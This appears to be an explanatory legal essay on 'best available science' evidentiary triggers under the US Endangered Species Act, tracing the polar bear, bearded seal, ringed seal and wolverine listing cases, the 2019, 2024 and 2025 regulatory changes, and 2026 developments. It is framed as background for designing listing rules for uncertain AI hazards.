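# Best-available-science listing standards and the regulation of uncertain AI hazards

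## How a legal list works and what "best available science" asks for

A legal list is an official register of species, chemicals or other things that a government treats differently from those not on it. Legislatures use lists when they cannot name every case in advance. They write a general rule, and an agency decides what falls under it. Each such decision is called a listing. The evidentiary trigger is the rule for what the agency must show, and on what evidence, before it may list anything. Legislators are now drafting triggers for the most capable AI models, whose dangers nobody can yet measure well. The older lists provide a long record of how such rules work once people sue over them.

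A listing attaches legal duties to a finding of fact. If the government finds that a hawk is in danger of extinction, for example, the law might prohibit shooting it and bar federal agencies from funding projects likely to wipe it out. Lawmakers can decide how much evidence the finding requires separately from how strict the duties are, so a government that dislikes a list can cut the duties without changing any finding. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973, which has been litigated for five decades, clearly illustrates both the finding and the duties.

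### What the agency must find

Congress gave the job of listing species to the Secretaries of the Interior and of Commerce. They have delegated it to the Fish and Wildlife Service for land and freshwater species, and to the National Marine Fisheries Service for most marine ones. The U.S. Code defines an endangered species as one "in danger of extinction throughout all or a significant portion of its range", with an exception for insect pests. NOAA Fisheries' *Glossary* repeats the statutory definition of a threatened species as one "likely to become an endangered species within the foreseeable future" across all or a significant part of its range.

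Neither definition sets a population size, a rate of decline or a probability of extinction. The agencies read "likely" as more likely than not, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that reading in *Alaska Oil and Gas Association v. Pritzker* (2016), a dispute over Arctic seals. The court added that an agency need not calculate the size of a threat or name an extinction date.

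The foreseeable future is the period over which an agency may predict that a species will become endangered. Under the regulation as revised in 2024, it extends as far as the agencies "can make reasonably reliable predictions" about the threats and the species' responses to them. In November 2025 the agencies proposed returning to the 2019 wording, under which it extends "only so far" as they can reasonably determine that both the threats and the responses are likely (Federal Register, 2025). The agencies describe the two texts as largely the same, but the 2019 wording seems stricter, since a forecast can be reliable and still put the odds of a threat below one half.

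Under section 4 of the Act (*Determination of endangered species and threatened species* in the U.S. Code), the danger must also come from at least one of five causes: damage to the species' habitat or range, overuse (by hunters or collectors, for instance), disease or predation, inadequate existing regulation, and any other natural or man-made factor. The last is a catch-all, so the list of causes excludes very little.

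The agency must decide "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available". Most of the phrase dates from a predecessor statute of 1969. "Commercial data" means trade records, such as sales of skins, not the cost of protection. Congress added "solely" in 1982 to keep economics out, so the agency may not consider that cost when deciding whether a species is in danger. The regulations spell out this rule with the phrase "without reference to possible economic or other impacts", which the agencies removed in 2019 and restored in 2024. The 2025 proposal would delete it again. Since "solely" stays in the statute, the deletion would not by itself let the agencies weigh costs.

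### From petition to final rule

An agency can begin a listing itself, but any interested person may also petition for one. Within 90 days, so far as practicable, the agency must decide whether the petition contains substantial information that listing "may be warranted". A petition can pass this screening test on fairly thin evidence. If the petition passes, the agency reviews the species' status and, within 12 months of receiving the petition, must find that listing is warranted, not warranted, or warranted but precluded.

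"Warranted but precluded" means that the species qualifies for listing but the agency is postponing it. Congress allowed this only where other pending listing proposals prevent the agency from acting and it is making "expeditious progress" on its lists. The petition then counts as resubmitted on the date of the finding, so the agency must make a new finding every year. It must also monitor the species in the meantime, and the petitioner can challenge the postponement in court. The species has none of the Act's protections while it waits.

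If listing is warranted, the agency publishes a proposed rule, notifies the affected states and counties, invites comments, and holds a public hearing if anyone asks for one in time. It has a year to finish, plus up to six months to gather more data if there is substantial disagreement about whether the data are sufficient or accurate. It must then either list the species or withdraw the proposal for lack of sufficient evidence. After a withdrawal, it may not propose the listing again without new information. If the agency meets every deadline, a petition takes about two years.

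The agency can use emergency listing to protect a species without notice and comment when an emergency poses a "significant risk to the well-being" of that species. The protection can take effect on the day of publication, but the agency must give detailed reasons. The protection lapses after 240 days unless the agency has completed the ordinary procedure by then.

An agency can keep a legal list short by missing deadlines, without ever making a finding that a court could fault. The Fish and Wildlife Service proposed listing the alligator snapping turtle as threatened in November 2021 and had still not issued a final rule five years later. The turtle appears in a table published with the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026). By the group's count, the Service had listed three species in nearly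 two years, all under court order, compared with an average of 34 a year since 1973. The group is suing over these delays and chose figures that support its case, but missed deadlines are a matter of public record.

### What a listing sets off

The largest duty falls on the federal government. Brennan, Roth and colleagues, all practising lawyers, set out the steps in *Square Pegs and Round Holes*. An agency whose action may affect a listed species must consult one of the two wildlife agencies. If harm is likely, the wildlife agency writes a biological opinion on whether the action would jeopardise the species' survival. If it would, the wildlife agency must suggest any reasonable alternatives that exist. "Action" includes permits, licences and grants, so the duty also covers a private dam or housing estate that needs a federal permit.

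The other main duty, which binds everyone, is not to "take" an endangered animal without authorisation. Taking includes harassing, harming, hunting, killing or capturing it. For decades the regulations defined harm to include habitat destruction that actually killed or injured wildlife. The agencies rescinded that definition in July 2026, effective in September. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA “Harm” Definition* (2026), the agencies will no longer treat habitat modification alone as a prohibited take.

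The statute's ban on taking has never automatically covered threatened species. The Fish and Wildlife Service used to extend it to them through a "blanket rule", which it dropped in 2019, restored in 2024 and dropped again in 2026. For species that it lists as threatened after August 20, 2026, only a rule written for that species can impose the ban, and the Service must consider economic impacts when it writes one, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026). It has set no deadline for writing these rules. An agency also considers economic impacts when it designates critical habitat, the areas essential to a species' conservation. Economic impacts cannot affect the decision to list a species as threatened, but they can now greatly affect the protection it receives.

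### "Available" and "possible"

Congress never defined "best scientific data available". Brennan and colleagues complain that the resulting case law is ambiguous and at times inconsistent, partly because data on rare species are usually vague and rest on professional judgment. The courts have been clear, though, that the best available science is the best evidence that exists when the agency decides, not the best that anyone could produce.

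The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., settled this in a case about the Queen Charlotte goshawk, a rarely seen forest hawk. Conservationists petitioned for its listing in 1994. The Fish and Wildlife Service refused because it expected the Forest Service to take protective steps. A trial judge ruled that possible future measures did not excuse the agency from deciding based on the existing record. When the agency reconsidered and refused again, the judge found the population estimates too weak to support any decision and ordered a better determination of the population, though neither side had argued that the law required a count.

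In *Southwest Center for Biological Diversity v. Babbitt* (2000), the D.C. Circuit reversed the order, holding that an agency has no obligation to conduct independent studies. The court repeated its 1989 statement that when the data are "quite inconclusive", the Secretary "may—indeed must—still rely on it". The trial judge's job was to decide which side the evidence in the record favored. The Ninth Circuit took the same position in the seal case, quoting an earlier decision that the best data available "does not mean the best scientific data possible".

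The "best available science" standard governs what evidence an agency uses, though people often take it for a rule in favour of protection. The goshawk case shows this, because the agency there used thin data to refuse a listing. An agency may not wait for better evidence or ignore evidence that is better than its own, but the standard does not determine what it should conclude from an inconclusive record.

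The Supreme Court set a minimum standard for evidence in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts had challenged a biological opinion that restricted their water to protect two species of fish. Justice Scalia wrote for the Court that the best-data requirement exists to keep agencies from applying the Act haphazardly, "on the basis of speculation or surmise", and also to prevent needless economic loss. The passage concerned consultation, where Congress used nearly the same words as for listing. Agencies can therefore rely on weak data but not on guesswork, though no court has drawn an exact line between the two.

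### Hazard and risk

Evidence also has to support the right claim, because evidence of a hazard does not by itself establish a risk. A hazard is something's capacity to cause harm, regardless of exposure. Risk is the probability and severity of harm under actual conditions. A fungus that kills every frog in a laboratory tank is a hazard to frogs. The risk to a particular species depends on whether the fungus can reach its ponds and survive there, and on how many frogs would recover.

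The Endangered Species Act has a risk standard. The Ninth Circuit held in 2001, in *Defenders of Wildlife v. Norton*, that evidence of lost habitat could not support a listing unless the agency gave a reasoned explanation of how the loss endangered the species. The agency in the seal case won because it had given that explanation. A risk standard is harder to meet than a hazard standard because the agency needs to know about exposure as well as harmfulness, and often nobody has measured exposure. A hazard standard lets an agency act sooner, but the agency will also list some things that would never have hurt anyone.

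### How closely courts check

Federal judges decide most challenges to a listing under the arbitrary-and-capricious test in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. They presume that the decision is valid and ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and showed, in the Ninth Circuit's words, "a rational connection between the facts found and the choices made". They do not ask whether they would have reached the same conclusion, and they defer most on scientific judgments, provided the agency has explained its method and disclosed the method's limits. An agency loses if it overlooks an important part of the problem, relies on factors that Congress ruled out, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. A well-explained refusal to list is about as likely to survive review as a well-explained listing.

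Until 2024, courts also deferred to agencies on the meaning of the law. Under *Chevron* (1984), if a statute was silent or ambiguous, judges had to accept the agency's reasonable reading even if they thought another was better. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still consider the agency's view, and they must respect choices that Congress has left to the agency. The Court left deferential review of factual findings in place.

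For a listing, this means that a judge decides what "likely" means but still defers to the agency's forecast of what will happen to the animal. The legal and scientific questions are sometimes hard to separate. For example, whether the "foreseeable future" can extend to the end of the century depends partly on what the phrase means and partly on how good the models are.

In the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Department of the Interior Restores Clear ESA Enforcement* (2026), the government defended ending the "harm" definition by arguing that *Loper Bright* requires agencies to follow the "single best meaning" of a statute. The Supreme Court had upheld that definition in 1995, relying partly on *Chevron*. The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Significant Final Revisions to Endangered Species Act Regulations* (2026) notes that the agencies justified the change mainly by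 statutory interpretation, with little of the scientific analysis usual in environmental rules, and predicts litigation over whether that is enough.

### Six questions for any trigger

Evidentiary triggers differ from one law to the next, and most of the differences come out in the answers to six questions.

1. What evidence counts? A law may confine the agency to data that already exist, or let it order new tests. It may or may not accept models and expert judgment.
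2. How probable must the harm be? "May", "likely" and "will" make three very different laws.
3. How far ahead may the agency look?
4. Who must prove it? Someone has to lose when the evidence runs out. For a new listing under the Endangered Species Act, the species does. A law could instead adopt a precautionary presumption, which resolves doubt in favour of protection, though the D.C. Circuit has forbidden the wildlife agencies to use one in consultations.
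5. Do costs count, and if so, in the finding or only in the duties?
6. How closely do courts check, on the facts and on the meaning of the law?

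## The polar bear and the bearded seal: listing on climate forecasts

Appeals courts took up the question of how far ahead an agency may look in cases about Arctic mammals that were still numerous, beginning with the polar bear. Judge Edwards's opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *In re Polar Bear* (2013) recounts the history of the bear's listing. The Center for Biological Diversity petitioned the Fish and Wildlife Service in February 2005, citing the effect of climate change on the bears' habitat. The Service finished a 262-page status review in December 2006 and proposed a listing a few weeks later. It then asked the US Geological Survey for more data and models, and the Survey produced nine reports. On 15 May 2008 the Service listed the polar bear as threatened throughout its range. The world then had an estimated 20,000 to 25,000 polar bears, in 19 populations.

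### From ice to bears

The Service reasoned that polar bears depend on sea ice for survival, that the ice is declining, and that climate change will shrink it enough to put the bear populations in jeopardy. Decades of field studies supported the first claim. Bears hunt seals from the ice, look for mates on it and cross it to reach their dens. With less ice they catch fewer seals, swim farther, burn more energy and raise fewer cubs. The Service could already see these effects in western Hudson Bay, near the southern end of the bears' range, where the ice melts away every summer and the population was falling. It expected the populations farther north to decline too.

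For the other two parts the Service relied on measurements of the ice and on climate models. Summer ice had hit a record low in 2007, and ice loss seemed to be about 30 years ahead of the models' average projection. Many models projected an Arctic without summer ice by the middle of the century. The models broadly agreed up to about 2050 because their emissions scenarios were similar until then. After that they diverged, depending on what the modellers assumed about population growth, technology and regulation. The Service therefore set the foreseeable future at 45 years.

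To project the number of bears, the Geological Survey built two models. The carrying capacity model multiplied the present density of bears in each of four ice regions by the area of ice that climate models projected there. If a region had 1,000 bears and was going to lose half its ice, the model projected 500 bears. The model assumes that density stays constant, which the Survey's scientists conceded was "almost certainly not valid". Bears on poor ice with few seals would presumably live farther apart.

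The Survey's other model was a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities at each step. It included the timing and location of the ice as well as its area, along with other stresses on the bears that the first model ignored. The Service described it as an "alpha" level prototype that needed more work. The model forecast that polar bears would most likely be extinct within the foreseeable future in two of the four regions, one where the ice melts completely in summer and one where it drifts away from the coast. About two-thirds of the world's polar bears lived in those regions.

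### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the listing

Nearly a dozen lawsuits followed. Industry groups, hunters and the State of Alaska argued that the listing was unwarranted, while some conservation groups argued that the Service should have listed the bear as endangered because it already faced imminent extinction. The district judge first sent the rule back because the Service had treated "in danger of extinction" as having one plain meaning. The judge ruled that, under *Chevron*, the Service had to recognise that the phrase was ambiguous and explain its reading. The Service reached the same result with a fuller explanation, and the judge upheld the listing in 2011. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would have to decide what the phrase means.

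The opponents who appealed accepted the climate science and the bear biology, named no study that the Service had missed, and agreed at oral argument that it had used the best available data. They disputed only what the data implied for the bears' survival, which is where judges defer most. Thirteen of the fourteen experts who reviewed the proposed rule had found it thorough and balanced. The fourteenth thought it flawed and biased, and objected that a listing would do nothing about global warming and would harm the Inuit. Because the premises were uncontested and the reviewers nearly unanimous, Edwards held that the court was bound to uphold the rule. The decision gives little guidance on how weak a forecast can be and still support a listing, since the challengers did not dispute the main forecast.

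The challengers attacked the two population models, the weakest part of the evidence. Edwards answered that the Service had hardly relied on them. It had published their methods, admitted their limits, and used them only to confirm "the general direction and magnitude" of trends it had already forecast from other evidence. An imperfect model is not enough reason to overturn a decision if the agency explains the model's assumptions and defends them when someone objects. The challengers also weakened their own case by quoting the Geological Survey's complaint that the Service made too little use of the models, which the Survey thought supported a stronger finding than the Service made.

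In a passing remark to a reviewer, the Service had written that it tried to use terms such as "likely" as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. The IPCC, the UN body whose reports the Service used, defines "likely" as a probability of 67 to 90 per cent. The challengers argued that the Service therefore had to show that the bears had at least a 67 per cent chance of becoming endangered. Edwards read the remark as applying only to climate forecasts. He concluded that "likely" had its ordinary meaning when applied to the bears' future, and that the Service did not have to define it further.

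The challengers also pointed out that ice would last longest in the far north of the Canadian archipelago, so some bears would survive past mid-century. Edwards agreed, and took this as support for the Service's choice of "threatened" over "endangered". Climate models projected ice loss across the bears' whole range, and in 2007 the Northwest Passage through that archipelago had opened completely for the first time on record.

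One objection was that listing the polar bear would end trophy imports, as it did. Since 1994 Americans who shot a bear from certain approved populations in Canada could bring the trophy home, and the hunts brought money to Native communities and to research. The Service replied that the effect of a listing is not a listing factor. This goes further than ignoring economic costs, because ending the imports could have hurt the bears themselves. Edwards did not decide whether the Service could have ignored that effect, since the Service had also found that the benefits of the hunts could not offset the loss of ice.

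### The dispute over the forecasts

A more sweeping attack on the forecasts came from outside the courtroom, in *Polar Bear Population Forecasts*, a 2008 audit of two of the Geological Survey's nine reports by J. Scott Armstrong, Kesten Green and Willie Soon. Armstrong and Green study forecasting methods, and Soon is an astrophysicist. Alaska had first hired them as consultants to assess the forecasts. They scored the reports against a checklist of forecasting principles that Armstrong had helped to compile. By their count, the report with the two population models properly applied 15 per cent of the relevant principles, and the other report 10 per cent. They called the forecasts unscientific and objected that climate models could not forecast ice in particular regions, that the Bayesian network rested on one expert's judgment, and that the other report projected nearly a century ahead from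 five years of data on bears.

Steven Amstrup, who had led the Survey's work on polar bears, replied with several colleagues in the same journal in 2009. They defended climate models as useful guides to future ice. They also argued that the checklist was too ambiguous and subjective to use in auditing scientific work, and that the auditors had misread the reports.

Armstrong and colleagues were right about the reliance on a single expert, and labeling the model "alpha" had more or less conceded the point. But their claim that nobody could forecast the ice was the one that mattered for the listing, because the Service had based its case on the ice and used the population models only as a check. Alaska did not press that claim on appeal.

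The record since then supports the direction of the forecasts better than their pace. Arctic summer ice reached a record low in September 2012 that no September through 2025 broke. Mark England and colleagues reported in 2025 that September ice had shown no statistically significant decline over the previous two decades. They attributed the pause to natural variability on top of continued warming, and climate models produce similar pauses. But the observation that ice loss was 30 years ahead of the models, which counted in favour of both the bear listing and the later seal listing, now looks like the product of an unusually fast spell.

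Nobody has shown a worldwide decline in polar bears. In 2015 Øystein Wiig and colleagues, writing for the International Union for Conservation of Nature, put the population at about 26,000, but that figure rests on patchy counts and does not show that numbers rose. The Western Hudson Bay population has fallen, as the Service predicted, from an estimated 842 bears in 2016 to an estimated 618 in 2021. Some other populations have held steady.

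The Survey's forecast implied that the world would lose about two-thirds of its polar bears by mid-century. That could still happen, but later work has projected a smaller decline. Eric Regehr and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the population had a 71 per cent chance of falling by more than 30 per cent within three bear generations, or 35 to 41 years, but only a 7 per cent chance of falling by more than half. A 30 per cent fall would leave about 18,000 bears. Whether a species in that condition is "in danger of extinction" is a matter of judgment, and the Act sets no numerical threshold.

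### How the Fisheries Service chose its climate models

The bearded seal was a harder case for the courts because the National Marine Fisheries Service had no evidence of a declining population, no reliable count and no population model. The seals are spread thinly over a huge area and spend much of their time under water, so the agency could give only a range for the present population. It listed the seals of the Bering and Chukchi Seas as threatened in December 2012 because it expected their sea ice to disappear by 2095.

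After the Center for Biological Diversity petitioned in 2008, the agency appointed a review team of eleven scientists, one of them a climate specialist. The team first worked out what the seals need. Bearded seals feed mostly on the sea floor, in water 50 to 200 metres deep, and they use broken ice floating over those shallows to give birth, nurse, mate and moult. Without this ice they would probably have their pups on shore, within reach of polar bears and walruses, or follow the ice into deep water where there is less to eat. The forecast therefore had to cover particular months and places, because ice over deep water or in the wrong season would not help the seals.

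The agency based that forecast on the models in the IPCC's 2007 assessment, as the Ninth Circuit described in its 2016 decision. The projections up to 2050 relied on existing data about current emissions. For the second half of the century, the IPCC had run 24 models with slightly different assumptions to find upper and lower bounds for warming, and the results for the Arctic varied a good deal. The agency therefore narrowed the set, favouring models with a good reputation for Arctic sea ice. It ran them under medium and high emissions scenarios and projected the ice for each month from March to July in every decade from 2025 to 2095.

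The agency then compared the models' output with government observations of the ice in each sea. Six models performed reliably in the Chukchi and East Siberian Seas, four in the Beaufort and eastern Bering Seas, and only one in the western Bering Sea. When the agency applied the reliable models to the seals' habitat, they projected that by 2050 no ice would remain in the Bering Sea in May and June, and that by 2095 several areas where the seals give birth would have none from April to June.

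Testing the models against past ice was sensible, but a model that passes can still forecast future ice incorrectly. When only one model passes, the agency also loses the range of results that would show how uncertain the forecast is.

The agency commissioned a second round of review on the timing and size of the climate effects because its reviewers had disagreed most about them. It held hearings in Anchorage, Barrow and Nome, and added newer studies that predicted a nearly ice-free summer Arctic by mid-century. Most reviewers accepted the long-term projections as the best available. One thought the agency had probably greatly underestimated the uncertainty of an 80-year prediction.

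### A threshold and a date

Oil companies, the State of Alaska, the North Slope Borough and several Native organisations sued, arguing that the seals were plentiful and that the agency should wait and see. In July 2014 Judge Ralph Beistline of the federal district court in Alaska agreed and struck the listing down. He called the prediction beyond 50 years "too speculative and remote". He also faulted the agency for not giving a predicted fall in population, an extinction threshold, or the probability of reaching that threshold within a stated time.

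These demands were logical, because a species is in danger of extinction only if its numbers may fall too low for it to recover. Without knowing the current population, how fast it will fall and the level below which it cannot recover, there is no obvious way to tell a species that will be in danger from one that will merely be less common. Beistline doubted that the agency could reasonably assess the risk without those figures.

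The Ninth Circuit reversed the decision in October 2016, in an opinion by Judge Richard Paez that relied mainly on the word "available". Nobody had or could get the figures that Beistline wanted, so his test would have forced the agency to wait until it could measure the decline, the tipping point and the year the seals would reach it, when a listing might come too late. The word "likely" did not require such figures either.

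The court also disagreed with Beistline about the evidence. Both sides accepted that the ice would melt and disagreed only about how fast, how far and with what effect. The agency had explained how it handled the volatile projections after 2050 and had disclosed their shortcomings. Beistline had also overlooked the projections to 2050, which rested on firmer data. The court observed that even if warming stopped in 2050, the seals would already have lost most of their ice in the months when they breed. The listing could probably have stood on the projections to 2050 alone, so the ruling on 2095 is less daring than it first appears.

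The agency's case was weakest on whether losing ice would harm the seals. Alaska suggested that bearded seals might manage in deep water, and the agency answered that no reliable data showed them living there all year or able to adapt to it. Beistline had counted the lack of data on adaptability against the agency, but the appeals court counted it against Alaska. The Act has no rule for which side bears that kind of doubt. The agency prevailed because it had a body of research on the seals' current behavior, while Alaska had only a hypothesis about how they might adapt. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

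### The memorandum on the foreseeable future

The plaintiffs had also objected that the agency had changed how far ahead it forecast. In earlier decisions on Arctic species, it had stopped at 2050. It changed its approach because of memorandum M-37021, which the Interior Department's chief lawyer issued on 16 January 2009. No statute or regulation then defined "foreseeable future". The memorandum advised that an agency may look as far ahead as it has reliable data on the threats to a species, their effects on the species and how they operate over time. The period can therefore differ between species, and between threats to the same species.

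The Fisheries Service, which is in a different department, adopted this approach for the bearded seal and acknowledged the change. The Ninth Circuit accepted it. An agency that changes a policy must give a reasoned explanation, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

The memorandum's test let the agency look ahead to 2095 for a seal threatened by warming, because physics makes the broad course of warming predictable. The same test might allow only a few years for a threat that depends on next year's politics or on an unfamiliar disease. It also leaves the agency to decide what counts as reliable.

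### Trying to delist the ringed seal

The Fisheries Service also listed the Arctic ringed seal as threatened in 2012, on similar reasoning. Ringed seals raise their pups in snow caves on the ice, so the agency considered snow depth as well as ice. Alaska later petitioned for delisting, and the agency rejected the petition at the 90-day screening stage in November 2020. A Ninth Circuit panel upheld the rejection on 11 July 2025 in *State of Alaska v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, an unpublished decision that does not bind later courts.

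A party that petitions against an earlier listing decision must generally present information that the agency has not already considered. Alaska offered newer climate projections, and the agency found them consistent with those it had used in 2012. The agency set aside the lowest emissions scenario as unrealistic because it depends on technologies that are not widely used, and judged that current emissions matched the high-end scenarios. The panel found this reasonable. The choice of scenario was more contestable than its short opinion suggests. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters had argued in *Nature* in January 2020 that the highest scenario was increasingly implausible and that researchers should stop presenting it as business as usual.

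Alaska also cited studies of how the seals were responding to the loss of ice. The agency answered that it had never based the listing on a fall in the seals' numbers or health, or assumed that a climate-driven decline would be detectable soon. The panel accepted this too. A healthy population today is therefore no evidence against the listing, since the agency expected one. This reasoning is sound, because a threat decades ahead cannot show up in today's counts, but it leaves opponents with few ways to prove the agency wrong. To undo a listing of this kind, they have to change the forecast of ice and snow or show that the seals can do without them, and showing that they can might take decades of observation.

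### What the listings changed

The Service listed the polar bear as threatened because of greenhouse gas emissions, but the listing did nothing to limit them. Threatened status, unlike endangered status, allowed the Service to write a special rule under section 4(d) of the Act, and it issued one the same day. The rule largely kept the existing protections of the Marine Mammal Protection Act. It also exempted activities outside the bear's range from the ban on unintentional take, so a power station in Ohio could not violate that ban by contributing to Arctic warming.

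The special rule left in place federal agencies' duty to consult, but Interior Department lawyers advised in 2008 that a single project's emissions did not trigger that duty, because nobody could trace a particular loss of ice to those emissions. A court later made the Service redo the special rule because it lacked an environmental review, but the 2013 version kept the exemption. The Fisheries Service decided in 2012 that the bearded seal needed no ban on taking at all.

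Separating the finding that a species is threatened from any duty to regulate emissions may have made the listings easier to defend. The Service could follow the climate evidence to its conclusion because a listing did not trigger expensive regulation. If these listings had required the government to close power stations, it would have had a strong motive to find the forecasts too uncertain.

The end of automatic protection in July 2026 most affects species like these, because an agency that lists an animal on a forecast nearly always lists it as threatened, since "endangered" describes a present danger. The polar bear has its own rule and keeps its protections, and other species already on the list keep theirs. For new listings, the Fish and Wildlife Service intends to issue a tailored rule at the same time, as it did between 2019 and 2024, according to Beveridge & Diamond. According to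 ABC News' *US cancels automatic protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions* (2026), about 30 species, including the monarch butterfly and the California spotted owl, were awaiting a decision on a proposed threatened listing in July 2026.

Supporters of the change argued that automatic protection had discouraged recovery. Two groups that sued over the 2024 version, the Rocky Mountain Elk Foundation and the Property and Environment Research Center, objected that landowners gained nothing when a species on their land improved from endangered to threatened, because the restrictions stayed the same. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, complained that nearly 97 per cent of the species ever listed were still on the list (Fortozo, 2026, *USFWS finalizes additional ESA reforms*). The incentive argument has some force for animals that live on farms and ranches, but none for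 the polar bear, because no landowner can relieve its main threat, the loss of sea ice. The bear will also count as a failure by Burgum's measure for as long as the ice keeps shrinking.

### Three versions of the listing regulations

The agencies have also rewritten the regulations that govern listing decisions, which first defined "foreseeable future" in 2019. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Listing Endangered and Threatened Species and Designating Critical Habitat* (2025) shows the proposed changes to the 2024 text, three of which affect listings that depend on forecasts.

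| | 2019 rule | 2024 rule | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the foreseeable future extends | "Only so far" as the agencies can reasonably determine that both the threats and the species' responses "are likely" | As far as the agencies can make "reasonably reliable predictions" about the threats and the responses | Same as 2019 |
| The words "without reference to possible economic or other impacts" | Deleted | Restored | Deleted |
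| Delisting a species that has neither died out nor recovered | No new information needed | Only if new information has appeared since the listing | No new information needed |

Under all three versions, the agencies must set the period case by case, using the best available data, and none requires a specific number of years. The Arctic listings would probably have been upheld under any of them, since the courts had already accepted that the harm was likely.

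The wording could matter more for a species that faces several moderate threats. Suppose an animal faces two independent threats, each with a 40 per cent chance of endangering it within 50 years, and the agency can estimate those odds reliably. The chance that at least one will endanger it is 64 per cent, so the animal is likely to become endangered. The agency can count both threats under the 2024 wording, but on a strict reading of the 2019 wording it can count neither, because neither is likely by itself. The agencies may not read the text so strictly, but an opponent of a listing could ask a court to.

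The statute keeps costs out of the listing decision whichever economic wording the regulations use. The agencies said in 2019 that they deleted the phrase so they could tell the public what a listing would cost. Holland & Hart's *Recent Protected-Wildlife Developments* (2026) describes the aim of the new proposal as closer alignment with the statutory text. Publishing a cost estimate beside a decision that must not depend on costs does invite suspicion, and a court would have trouble detecting whether the estimate had influenced an official who never mentioned it.

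The proposal was not yet final when Holland & Hart reviewed it on 18 August 2026. The firm expected a final rule before the end of the year, but news coverage up to mid-November reported none, so the 2024 wording appeared to be still in force. On 30 March 2026, a federal district court in California upheld the regulation's standard for the foreseeable future. It also struck down part of the separate rules on consultation, which had limited agencies to effects that were "reasonably certain to occur". The court held that this limit conflicted with the statute's word "likely" and excluded relevant scientific evidence. The government has appealed.

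The delisting change has received less attention than the other two, although it could matter most for the Arctic seals. Under the 2024 text, an agency that wants to delist a species that has not recovered must cite something learned since the listing. Under the proposal, it could reexamine the evidence it already had and conclude that the species never met the definition. A future administration could then try to delist the bearded seal using the same projections that the Ninth Circuit accepted in 2016. It would have to explain why it now read them differently, and judges would defer to that explanation too if it was reasoned.

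## The wolverine, the walrus and the dunes sagebrush lizard: reasons given for not listing

Agencies also cite weak forecasts as a reason not to list a species. Courts have overturned some of these refusals and upheld others, depending mostly on how the agency handled the evidence it had.

### The wolverine and its snow

The wolverine is the largest land-dwelling member of the weasel family. No more than about 300 live in the United States outside Alaska, mostly in western mountains and sometimes in groups of fewer than ten. Females dig dens in deep snow to raise their young, and the snow has to last into spring. Petitions to list the wolverine in 1994 and 2000 failed at the screening stage, according to *Defenders of Wildlife v. Jewell* (D. Mont. 2016). After several lawsuits, the Fish and Wildlife Service proposed in February 2013 to list it as threatened.

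The proposal relied on two studies. Jeff Copeland and colleagues used satellite images from seven springs to map where snow lasted until 15 May, and compared the map with 562 known dens in North America and northern Europe. Nearly 98 per cent of the dens lay where snow had lasted that long in at least one of the seven years, and the other twelve turned out to be in snow too. Kevin McKelvey and colleagues projected future snow cover by averaging ten climate models that had reproduced the region's past climate well, assuming medium emissions, and converting the results to a scale suited to mountains. In their projection, 67 per cent of the historical spring snow cover would remain by 2045, and 37 per cent by 2085.

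Several western states objected. Montana, which had a trapping season to protect, called the research a hypothesis and pointed out that wolverines had been spreading for 50 years while the climate warmed. Five of the seven peer reviewers supported the proposal. The other two, who had worked on the den study, argued that wolverines do not need snow as late as 15 May and that the projections therefore exaggerated the loss of habitat.

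In April 2014 the Service put these questions to a panel of nine experts. Each expert distributed 100 points among the possible answers, spreading them out to show doubt. The panel agreed almost unanimously that wolverines need deep snow to den. It thought the snow projections were about right up to 2045 and, if anything, too mild for 2085, and it saw no sign that using them to predict habitat would bias the results in one direction. The experts were cautiously optimistic about the wolverine's near future, but all nine were pessimistic about its prospects at the end of the century.

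The Service's ecological staff recommended listing the wolverine. Noreen Walsh, the regional director, disagreed, and in August 2014 the Service withdrew the proposal. It said the climate models were too coarse to show what would happen to snow at particular den sites. It also said nobody knew whether wolverines den in snow for warmth, for protection from predators or to store food, so nobody could predict how they would respond to losing it. It added that wolverines seemed to be spreading and that the country had room for about twice as many.

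### What the Montana court required

Judge Dana Christensen struck down the withdrawal on 4 April 2016. He found nothing in the record that could outweigh the snow projections. The states had criticised the projections without offering contrary evidence. An official's memorandum had relied on a Colorado study that did not address spring snow in the northern Rockies, and Walsh had drafted her reasons before she received the memorandum. The Service had also treated the panel's answers as a sign of serious disagreement, although they mostly supported the projections.

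The Service acknowledged that nobody had produced finer-scale projections for the wolverine. Christensen held that the Service could not insist on more certainty than scientists studying the question had so far reached. He thought its demand for a mechanism explaining why wolverines need snow bordered on the absurd. If wolverines den only in snow and the snow is disappearing, the threat exists whatever the reason they need it.

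The Service had made a similar mistake about the wolverine's small numbers. It reported an effective population (roughly the number of animals that breed) of about 35 in the northern Rockies, though studies suggested that at least 50 were needed to preserve genetic diversity for even a few generations. It still found no threat, because nobody had documented any harm. Christensen replied that a lack of data on an animal this hard to study did not show that it was safe.

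The Service's best argument was that the country had spare habitat, and Christensen said little about it. A 2013 estimate put the capacity of that habitat at 644 wolverines. If capacity shrank in proportion to the snow, it would fall to about 430 in 2045, which is more than the present population, and to about 240 in 2085. This calculation is crude, like the carrying capacity model for polar bears. It also assumes that wolverines could still reach every patch, although the 2013 proposal had warned that shrinking patches would cut the groups off from one another. Even so, a decision not to list that worked through this argument and defended a horizon of about 30 years would have been harder to overturn.

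Christensen suspected that pressure from western states explained the reversal, but he said that the legal question was whether the Service's stated reasons justified the withdrawal. He closed by saying that the Act requires the Service to act at the "earliest possible, defensible point in time", a phrase that is not in the statute. In a law review comment, *Defenders of Wildlife v. Jewell (D. Mont. 2016)*, Horan (2017) urged other courts to adopt Christensen's approach but conceded that listing cases set limited precedent because they depend so much on their facts.

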